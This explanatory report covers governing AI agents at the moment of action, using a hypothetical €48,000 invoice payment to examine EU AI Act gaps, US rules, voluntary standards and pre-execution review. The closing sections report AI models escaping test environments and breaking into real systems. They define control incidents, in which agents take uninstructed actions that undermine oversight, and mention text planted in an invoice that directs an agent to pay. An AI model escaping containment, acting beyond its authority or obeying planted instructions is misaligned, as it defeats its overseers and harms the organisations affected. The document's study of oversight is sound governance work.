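# Governing AI Agents Action by Action: Gaps in Current Rules, Review Before Execution, and the Evidence Each Action Should Leave

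## AI agents, their actions and the people responsible for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other systems through tools. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary software that connects it to databases, email, payment systems and other services. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write code. Governing agents means deciding which of their actions may take effect, who makes that decision and on what evidence, and who is responsible for the result.

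Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that oversight of earlier AI systems centred on whether a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, was correct. That approach does not suit agents well. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a shift from tools to actors. Someone who asks a language model for marketing copy still decides what to do with the copy, whereas an agent can book a flight or carry out a transaction itself.

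### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The study does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model.

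The word "acts" needs some care, because the model itself never runs anything. It produces text, and when a task needs a tool, the text takes the form of a tool call: a structured request that contains the name of a function and the arguments for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the sequence:

1. The developer's application sends the model a message together with a list of available tools.
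2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application reads the arguments out of the call and runs the operation, for instance a database query or a file write.
4. The application sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far.
5. The model issues another call, or it gives a final answer and the loop ends.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same division of labour for the models it hosts. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the call usually reaches the application only after it has run. Where a tool runs therefore determines who can check a call before it runs.

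A side effect is a change in the world outside the agent, such as a sent email or an altered record. It occurs in the third of these steps, when software carries out the call. Until then, the call is only text, which the software can still discard.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. The owner of a tool runs a server that publishes the tool's name, description and expected arguments, and the agent's software sends calls to that server. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show the user a confirmation prompt. The protocol also does not prescribe any particular form of interaction with the user. An agent can therefore conform to MCP whether it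 asks the user before every call or never asks.

### A purchasing agent and an invoice for €48,000

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent in its purchasing department. The company has a policy, a written rule that sets the conditions an action must meet. This policy requires a named finance officer to approve any payment above €10,000. An employee asks the agent to deal with a supplier's invoice for €48,000.

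The model first issues a call to read the invoice, and the accounting system returns the supplier's name and the amount. Its second call fetches the purchase order, which matches the invoice. Its third call fetches the supplier's record, which includes the bank account for payments. Someone changed those bank details the day before. The model then issues a fourth call, to the payment tool, with the amount (€48,000), the supplier, the account and the invoice number as arguments.

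At this point the money is still in the company's account. Three calls have read information, and the fourth is a proposal that becomes a payment only if the surrounding software runs it. The supplier may have changed banks, or the new bank details may be a mistake or a fraud. A reviewer cannot tell from the payment call which is true, or whether the finance officer has approved anything.

### Output, action and what can be undone

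If the model had only written that the invoice looked ready for payment, it would have produced an output that the employee could doubt and check with the supplier. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) distinguishes inference (running the model), which produces information, from execution, which produces consequences. People can ignore or revise information, but execution changes the state of a system. Fatmi's company develops software to control this boundary and so has an interest in drawing it sharply, but the distinction does not depend on the product.

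In practice, a call that only reads data can change the consequences of a later call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. The agent may have permission for each step, but the two together may leak confidential data.

Actions also differ in how far anyone can undo them. MCP lets a tool's owner indicate this with labels, which Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explain in a blog post. The owner can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat with the same arguments, or able to reach external parties. Whether a tool is safe to repeat matters for payments, since software that retries after a lost connection might otherwise pay an invoice twice. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. The maintainers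 stress that the labels are hints and guarantee nothing, and that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. The labels also don't show how reversibility varies between calls to the same tool. One payment tool may settle a €40 bill with a long-standing supplier and send €48,000 to an account that is a day old.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article on the company's coding agent, grades harm on a finer scale, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace, which is fully reversible, scores 0; deleting rows from a production database scores 7; and leaking a company's entire source code, which nobody can undo, scores 10. A company with a good backup can restore the deleted rows and a company without one cannot, so reversibility depends partly on what the deployer has arranged beforehand. Similarly, the company that paid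 the invoice can ask for its €48,000 back, but whether it gets the money depends on the recipient and the banks. The payment is therefore a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something outside the agent and is hard or impossible to undo.

### The parties

At least six parties have some connection with the payment.

| Party | What it does | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
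| Model provider | Trains the language model and sells access to it | The AI company whose model issues the calls |
| System provider | Combines model, harness and tools into a working agent | The software firm that supplied the purchasing agent |
| Deployer | Uses the agent in its own work and sets its permissions | The company that owes the €48,000 |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The employee in purchasing |
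| Tool owner | Operates the system in which the action takes effect | The operator of the payment system |
| Affected outsider | Bears consequences without having chosen the agent | The supplier waiting for its money |

One organisation can fill several roles. A company that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer, and Anthropic provides both the model and the system for Claude Code. The law gives providers and deployers different duties. The finance officer works for the deployer and, unlike the user, has to judge a payment that someone else initiated. Many products do not separate these two jobs. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the person who wants the task done is often also the person the agent asks for permission, and so has to pursue a goal and supervise its pursuit at the same time.

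None of the six necessarily sees the whole run. The model provider sees the text that passes through its model, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, acknowledges that the company cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. The company also cannot tell whether a financial trade that its model orders actually takes place. The operator of the payment system receives a well-formed instruction but may receive nothing about the invoice behind it. The supplier knows only whether the money has arrived. The deployer is probably best placed to reconstruct the run, provided that its systems kept the records.

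Because this knowledge is scattered, responsibility is harder to assign. Kolt argues that the law must allocate liability among those who design, operate and use agents, and that agents should serve wider interests than those of their direct users because they also affect third parties. Reid and colleagues ask, more concretely, that every agent have a responsible party whom others can identify and who answers for the agent's actions and for the business process it carries out. An organisation can meet that demand by naming someone without giving that person a view of the run or the power to stop it.

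### Four moments of oversight

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. People can oversee the €48,000 payment at four points: testing before the company deploys the agent, review between the payment call and the payment, monitoring while the run continues, and audit afterwards.

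Before deployment, the company can run the agent on sample invoices, including some with recently changed bank details, and count how often it requests a payment it should not. Testing shows patterns across many cases that a single payment would not reveal, but it cannot cover this invoice, which does not exist yet. One round of testing also cannot settle how the agent will behave, because it may take different steps on the same task from one run to the next; Kaptein and colleagues conclude that there is no single behaviour to verify. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford.

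In pre-execution review, a person or software that applies the company's rules examines the actual proposal, including the amount, the payee and the account. A justified refusal at this stage causes the company little more than a delay. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) tests whether an organisation's claim of human oversight is sincere by asking whether the action contains a point of intervention before the relevant consequence. The reviewer cannot observe the outcome, and often cannot see the history either. Kaptein and colleagues note that approving one specific action leaves open whether the steps that led to it already broke a rule. They also doubt that people can give proper attention to all the requests that many agents would generate.

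Monitoring covers the whole run, so it can reveal patterns that no single call shows, such as a third payment to the same supplier in one morning. It may come too late to stop that third payment, but in time to stop the next one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a dilemma in which close monitoring removes the autonomy the company wanted from an agent, while looser monitoring misses failures that become visible only over many actions.

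Finally, an auditor can see the consequences of an action, which nobody could see earlier. For example, the supplier may complain three weeks later that no money came. But an auditor depends on the evidence that the systems kept, and cannot stop a payment that has gone out. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) makes the same point about the tools that companies use to record agents' runs, which collect data for later inspection and do not influence the agent during the run.

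Three terms for such evidence recur in the literature. A log, in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a piece of data; according to NIST's *message digest* entry, changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. If the company stores the hash of the payment request that the finance officer approved, it can later detect a change to even one digit of the account number. A digital signature lets others verify cryptographically who signed a piece of data and that the data has not changed since, and NIST's *digital signature* entry adds that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. Neither a hash nor a signature guarantees that the content is true. For example, the signature on a change of bank details can be used to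 check whose key signed it, but not whether the account belongs to the supplier.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a test for where a requirement belongs. The criteria for enforcing it at the point of action include whether anyone can observe the relevant event before or at that moment, and whether intervention can come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. The €10,000 rule meets both criteria, since the amount appears in the call and an invoice can usually wait for an officer's answer. A rule that the agent should treat suppliers evenly over the year would fail, because no single payment can show whether the agent has done so. On this view, that rule belongs in the design of the system or in a later audit.

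### How often agents act without approval

In coding, where agents are most established, at least one major product no longer asks a person to approve each step by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each tool call, and the user gets no prompt for most of them. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Even before the change, in June, 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

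The broadest figures come from Anthropic's earlier study, published in February 2026, which sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, a weaker condition than human approval of each action, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Claude itself classified the calls, the data cover only one provider, and Anthropic could not see any human review that customers carried out further downstream. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and finance for no more than a few per cent, so the figures are little help in judging how companies supervise agents that pay invoices.

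## What binding law requires of an agent's actions, and where it stops

The company in the purchasing case imposed the €10,000 rule on itself. Without it, the agent could send €48,000 to a day-old bank account before anyone reviewed the payment. Whether any law would prevent this depends more on how legislators have classified AI systems than on the payment itself.

A governance gap is a harm or duty for which at least one of four things is missing. There is a coverage gap if no rule applies, an assignment gap if a rule applies but nobody is responsible for carrying it out, a timing gap if no check happens before the harm does, and an evidence gap if nobody keeps the evidence needed to establish what happened. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a law may name a responsible person but allow a payment to go out before that person reviews it, and a company may keep excellent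 records of a payment that no rule governed.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that this was deliberate, because the legislature chose to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent that pays invoices meets every part of that definition. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are much more critical of the Act but agree that most agents qualify.

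Qualifying under the Act brings few duties by itself, since most of the Act's substantive requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if the product also needs a third-party assessment. The second covers AI intended for use in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, access to credit and the administration of justice. A system in an Annex III area can still fall outside the high-risk class under Article 6(3), for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment.

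The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies. It does not depend on how much money is at stake or whether a particular action can be undone. The Commission must consider reversibility when it proposes adding new uses to Annex III, but a provider classifying its own system does not have to.

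This works reasonably well for a tool with one job. A general-purpose agent may both draft letters and rank job applicants, and its provider may have had neither use in mind. In draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, the European Commission proposed to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. These guidelines are not law, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

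Even simpler systems are often hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% had no clear risk class. The study dates from March 2023, before the legislature settled the final text, so the share may be lower today.

### New dates and late standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many papers about agents still give the old date. Sources disagree about when the legislature adopted the change, mostly because adoption took several steps. The Council of the EU (2026) gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for its own decision. The regulation is dated 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it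 entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amendment's recitals, once one unit has been lawfully marketed, later units of the same type and model get the same grace period as long as the design stays the same. That condition could cause a lot of argument over agents, because a provider may replace the underlying model, add a payment tool or rewrite the harness several times a year, and the amendment does not specify which of these counts as a significant change.

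The official reason for the delay was that the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready. A harmonised standard is a technical specification from the European standards bodies. Once the Official Journal lists it, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry in January, but the drafts on risk management, on cybersecurity and on logging, transparency and human oversight had not yet entered theirs. The standards bodies had set the fourth quarter of 2026 as their target and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

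The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft on logging and oversight, suggests that the standard will follow the Act closely. The draft has clauses on events that indicate a risk, events that indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the provider or deployer monitor the system. Only remote biometric identification has its own record-keeping clause, with headings for the input data and the people involved in review.

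Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they gave Brussels more time. For agents, this seems mostly right. The amendments mention agents once, in a new Annex XIV, which lists the kinds of AI that an assessment body can apply to assess and imposes no duty on an agent's provider or deployer. The annex puts "agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. But another code covers generative systems built on general-purpose models, which describes most current agents, so it is unclear which code an assessor of such an agent would need.

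### Duties that come with the high-risk class

Once the new dates have passed, Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to maintain a risk management system as a continuous process over the agent's whole lifecycle. This suits agents better than a single test before sale. But Article 9(3) limits the process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues infer that harms from unforeseen real-world interactions may fall outside the process.

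The logging rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. For most systems, the rule lists no required fields. A log could serve these purposes without showing which person approved a particular tool call or which rule that person applied.

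The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide in any particular situation to disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article does not require anyone to use these abilities before a given action takes effect.

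Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the exception. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people and record the time of use, the reference database and the matching input. A related rule requires a judicial or administrative authority to authorise searches of recorded material in criminal investigations, in advance or within 48 hours. So the legislature could write rules for a single action, with a named check, a deadline and a minimum record. It did so where a mistaken match could put the wrong person under suspicion, and left the details to providers for the other uses in Annex III.

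According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer that rents an agent may therefore have few logs to keep if they stay on the provider's servers.

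Article 26 probably requires deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, although Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it does not. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would be an odd phrase if they could skip the measures. If the instructions state that a recruiter must confirm every rejection, it is hard to say that a deployer that lets the agent send rejections alone is following them. The criticism is stronger when the provider writes only that staff should supervise the system appropriately, because Article 26 does little to make that instruction more specific.

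Proving oversight is a separate difficulty. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that teams often treat an organisational chart as sufficient evidence of oversight. It recommends a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is trade advice, and the August 2026 deadline in the article's title is out of date, but the list fairly describes what a deployer would want to show an inspector.

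Finally, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, under a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance on this plan, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The monitoring duty will probably not apply to any system until December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in Article 6 that classify systems as high-risk. They did not postpone Article 72 itself, which is in a different chapter from the other duties. Like other monitoring, monitoring under Article 72 also happens too late to prevent the actions that reveal a problem.

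### The purchasing agent

The purchasing agent most likely falls outside all of this. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by what they do, and their finance category includes extracting data from invoices, matching invoices to purchase orders and triggering payments. They mark this category as high-risk only where the agent evaluates creditworthiness, and checking a supplier's invoice doesn't involve deciding whether a person should get a loan.

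The Act's high-risk rules do not cover the €48,000 payment, and the other gaps follow from this. Article 14 does not require the provider to build in a point at which the finance officer can refuse the payment. Article 26 does not require the company to appoint a finance officer, and Article 12 does not require a log. The company and the provider have a general duty to support AI literacy among their staff, but the amended version no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Data protection law applies if the supplier's record contains personal data.

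Payment law addresses the problem more directly than AI law does. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, banks in the euro area must compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises a credit transfer in euros, and must warn the payer of a mismatch. If the new account belongs to a stranger, the bank should notice. But the payer may go ahead despite the warning, and a business that submits payments in batches can opt out of the check. The check also does not establish whether the finance officer approved anything. An agent with authority to confirm payments could receive the warning and confirm anyway, unless the company has written a rule for that case.

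The agent could still fall within the Act if it is a general-purpose office agent whose provider has not properly excluded high-risk uses. The draft guidelines would then make the whole system high-risk, including its invoice work. Two companies could therefore make identical payments with only one subject to Articles 9 to 15, because their providers' documentation differs.

Leaving invoices out of the Act's high-risk rules can be defended. Those rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that loses €48,000 has lost its own money, which it has the incentive and the means to protect. A job applicant can't set a spending limit on somebody else's agent. This is a good reason for the legislature to have started elsewhere, but it is less convincing for the supplier, who can't set such a limit either.

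### The hiring agent

Suppose the same company also uses an agent to screen job applications. It reads CVs, ranks the candidates, invites some to an interview and emails a rejection to the rest. Annex III, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, these systems are covered because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

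The exceptions in Article 6(3) are unlikely to help the provider. In a draft example, the European Commission concludes that a system cannot use them if its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself change this. In *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement matters only if it helps show that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or a refinement of work a person has already completed.

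From 2 December 2027, the Act's rules cover the hiring agent. They assign design duties to the provider and require the company to give oversight to competent people with the authority to act. The company must also tell its workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using the system, and must inform the applicants. The hiring agent therefore differs sharply from the purchasing agent in both coverage and the assignment of duties.

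The difference in timing is smaller. A recruiter must be able to override the ranking, but the agent may send the rejections at night, and Article 14 does not explicitly require it to wait for a recruiter to review them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, adds some pressure to wait. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. To stay outside that article, a company needs a person to take a real part in the decision, which in practice means before the email goes out.

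The evidence the Act requires is also incomplete. The company must keep the logs under its control for six months, and the logs must support monitoring. If an applicant complains, the logs may show that the agent ranked her 40th and sent an email at 02:14. The Act does not expressly require them to record the recruiter's name, what the recruiter saw, or whether he or she looked at all. It is also unclear whether a log could prove a legal finding such as discrimination.

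### The objection that the Act regulates artefacts

For Gardhouse and colleagues, the trouble lies deeper than the list of uses in Annex III. Their argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The Act attaches its duties to discrete artefacts, namely models and systems, and sorts systems into risk classes by their intended use before they reach the market.
2. This works only if the artefact has a clear boundary at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and the duties can fall on clearly separate parties.
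3. An agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it has in use, which several parties control and which change after deployment.
4. The oversight duties in Article 14 work only if people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it.
5. Agents may act at a speed and scale that people cannot follow, and nobody can reverse some of their actions.
6. Therefore the Act applies to agents in principle but fits them badly.

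The third premise is the most persuasive. With access only to the invoice archive, the purchasing agent can do little harm. Once an administrator connects it to the payment tool, it can empty an account. The risk is then much greater, but the agent's legal class is unchanged, as are its model, its provider and its stated purpose of "handling invoices".

The paper's main example, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, supports a somewhat different point. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. An improved version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. These episodes show that an agent can be competent at one task and fail at the next in ways its developers did not predict. But a shop agent would almost certainly fall outside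 Annex III, so the example cannot show that the high-risk duties fail when they apply.

Their criticism of Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, also depends on the task. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, a task with no single correct answer. But a payment above €10,000 without the officer's approval is wrong under the company's policy, so accuracy has a clear meaning there.

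### The reply that the Act prescribes outcomes

A possible reply, based on Nannini and colleagues, is that the Act sets essential requirements and leaves the technical means to standards and providers so that the legislature does not have to rewrite it for each new architecture. Article 14 requires stronger oversight measures for more autonomous agents. Under Recital 73 of the Act's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, these measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A policy gate fits that description. A provider could have software hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, and cite Article 14 as the reason.

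This reply seriously weakens the fourth premise. Article 14 requires the provider to make the system's behaviour legible to the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, rather than presupposing that it already is. If the provider cannot do this, the system fails the requirement. Nannini and colleagues accept this and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act. The article also does not require every action to be reversible, since it refers to the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. If nobody can take back a rejection or a payment, the natural way to preserve a choice is to let the overseer disregard the proposal before the software carries it out. On this reading, the Act requires review before execution for some irreversible actions, although it does not use those words.

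The reply does not help much with the third premise, because Article 14, however flexible, governs only systems that Article 6 classifies as high-risk, and Article 6 depends on a system's stated purpose, not on the tools an administrator connects later. Article 25 partly remedies this. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the amended text requires the original provider to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access. But the original provider is exempt from this requirement if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Adding a payment tool to an invoice agent would probably not trigger Article 25 anyway, because paying invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses.

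Tool suppliers are another weak point. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the firms whose tools give agents much of their power are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies on contracts to bind them. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its tool suppliers, and the 2026 amendment adds fines for breaches. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. How to divide responsibility among all these parties is largely a matter of liability law.

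Relying on outcomes also has a practical limit. Providers can't build for "effectively overseen", and inspectors can't enforce it, until it has a definite meaning, and the standards that should define it are late. In most cases the provider assesses its own conformity and needs no regulator's approval before sale. Nannini and colleagues, who are more optimistic about the framework, report that as of early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. If the final standards tie stronger oversight to irreversible tool calls, the reply to the critics will look strong for high-risk agents. If they let each provider decide what is "appropriate", the critics will have been right in practice, even where they misread the text.

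### US brokerage rules

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that lawmakers turn to older fields that already regulate the settings in which agents work, such as financial regulation. US brokerage law is one example. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms under federal supervision. In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation and approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or reason in so many steps that their results become hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and decisions, and how to restrict what agents can do.

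These suggestions address the timing and evidence gaps more directly than the AI Act's general articles do, but they are not binding, and the report states that it creates no new legal requirements. The binding requirements come from rules that predate agents. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have written procedures under which a registered principal, a qualified supervisor, reviews the firm's securities transactions and leaves written evidence of the review. The duty applies to the transaction, so a firm cannot avoid it by letting an agent place the order. The rule still leaves a timing gap because firms may review transactions after the trade, and they may select which ones to review according to risk.

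The Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule narrows that gap for orders sent to an exchange. It requires brokers with direct access to maintain controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. These controls are software review before execution, required by binding law, and they apply equally to orders from a human trader, a simple algorithm or an agent. The rule does not cover the €48,000 payment, because the company that owes it is not a broker and paying a supplier is not a securities transaction.

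### State laws on developers and employers

American states have taken at least two approaches. In one, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act base their heavier duties on who develops a model, regardless of what a particular system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids some of the EU's classification problems but mainly covers large developers. A small firm that builds a capable purchasing agent on someone else's model may have no duties under either statute, and neither regulates the company that uses the agent to pay its suppliers.

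Illinois instead regulates the use of AI in employment decisions. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions where this has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and has required them to give notice that they use AI for these decisions. Illinois employers with hiring agents therefore have binding duties almost two years before European employers must comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Illinois law holds employers responsible for discriminatory results, but it does not require a person to review a rejection before the agent sends it.

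## What voluntary standards and official guidance leave unspecified

A company that wants to do more than the law requires can follow voluntary standards and official guidance. These do not depend on a legal risk class, so they apply to the purchasing agent as well as the hiring agent. To govern the €48,000 payment, a document would have to specify which actions need review, when the review happens, who does it, and what evidence must be kept. None of the main documents specifies all four, and in several cases the issuing body left them open on purpose.

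### Frameworks for the whole organisation

In the United States, the usual starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary, covers every sector and groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under several of these outcomes, an organisation should define and document its processes for human oversight, specify who does what when people and AI systems work together, and be able to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

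The company's €10,000 rule would fit these outcomes well, but so would a rule that lets the agent pay any invoice and has a manager read a summary once a month. The framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so the company decides when a payment needs a person's approval.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, is stricter in form. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, roles, risk assessment and internal audits, and outside bodies can certify a company against it. One control in its annex requires the organisation to decide in which phases of a system's life it keeps event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. But the organisation largely decides what goes into the logs, and it may omit a control if it can justify doing so.

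An auditor working from this standard would mainly check whether the company follows its own procedures. If a procedure exempts payments to existing suppliers from approval, the €48,000 transfer conforms even though the account is a day old. The standard is still useful once the company has a good rule, because it gives the company reason to put someone in charge of the rule and correct failures, but it does not connect the rule to the payment tool.

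### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

Both documents predate today's agents. In February 2026 NIST's AI centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST says the aim is AI that people adopt with confidence, that works securely on its users' behalf, and that can interoperate.

So far the initiative has consisted mostly of consultation, including a request for comments on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity that NIST issued shortly before the launch. NIST's AI news page lists no finished standard for agents between the launch and early December 2026. It lists related work, such as a report on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems.

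NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November 2026, announces a report on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. The areas for future work include monitoring and evidence collection, and clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users. NIST therefore regards two of the four matters, the evidence and the responsible person, as unfinished.

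### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". The order binds executive departments and agencies, but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December.

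NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which launched the agent initiative, is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's page still lists an assessment from earlier in 2026 under the old abbreviation.

The new term can mislead because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, whereas the US agencies now apply "SI" to systems already in use. The purchasing agent meets the agencies' definition of an "SI agent", which is close to the usual definition of an AI agent.

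### The October 2026 key practices

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. The US government responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on environments for testing AI models.

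Its central term is the control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be implicit, but they must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

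Applied to the invoice, the definition gives results that may surprise a finance department:

- If the agent pays the €48,000 without the officer's approval, and nobody told it to, the payment is probably a control incident. The document's own examples include unauthorised financial transactions.
- If software blocks that payment at the last moment, the company has had a near-miss.
- If an attacker has planted text in the invoice that directs the agent to pay, the payment counts as instructed. A footnote excludes such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.
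- If the officer approves the payment and the new account turns out to belong to a fraudster, the agent has done what it was told, and there is no control incident.

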